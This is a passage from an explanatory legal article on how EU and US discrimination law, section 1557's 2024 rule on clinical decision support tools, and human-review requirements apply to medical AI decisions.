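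A single patient can't see such a difference in error rates. In *Danfoss* (1989), women could not tell how their employer had calculated their wages. The Court of Justice held that if women earned less than men on average and the pay system was completely opaque, the employer had to prove that it was not discriminating. A patient could argue for the same approach to opaque medical AI, but would first need error rates for her group.

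European protection against discrimination also varies between groups. EU law bans sex discrimination in many services, but its main directive on age, disability and religion covers only employment. National laws may go further, as the UK's Equality Act does.

### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It covers most American hospitals, including private ones, because they take Medicare or Medicaid payments. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools".

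The definition includes automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions, from an AI system to a paper flowchart. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any protected characteristic as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination. These duties have applied since May 2025.

A hospital carrying out the duty to search for such inputs would have missed the cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the algorithm did not use race. The general ban could still apply, but the hospital would need to compare results between groups to find the problem. There is also some doubt whether a tool that decides alone "supports" clinical decision-making. Exempting it for that reason would make little sense, since patients would lose protection when the hospital removed the clinician.

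In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, but left the provision on decision tools in place. Enforcement may still be weak. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact, the American term for much of what Europeans call indirect discrimination. The department could also repeal the provision through a new rule, although the ban in section 1557 would remain unless Congress changed it.

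### Where the law requires a person

These laws overlap most in what they offer people who challenge a decision. Those people need reasons specific enough to answer, a review that can change the result, and a remedy if the decision was unlawful. Idaho had to give participants information they could use on appeal, and the AI convention would require something similar. Discrimination law gives patients less of a right to reasons, but it can require a hospital to justify unequal results that no individual patient could explain.

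Among the laws discussed here, only the insurance laws clearly require a human to make the initial decision, and they do so mainly for refusals. The ECHR has no such general rule, and the AI convention would allow human review after the decision. Under the Oviedo Convention, whether a human must decide first depends partly on professional standards. American due process law allowed Idaho to use a formula, provided that it was reliable and people could challenge the results.

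The case for human review is stronger on appeal. Federal Medicaid rules require hearings before impartial officials or other individuals who took no part in the initial decision. The EU Charter guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal to anyone who claims a violation of their rights under EU law. But a court may take years to hear a case, which is too long for a patient with a growing tumour.
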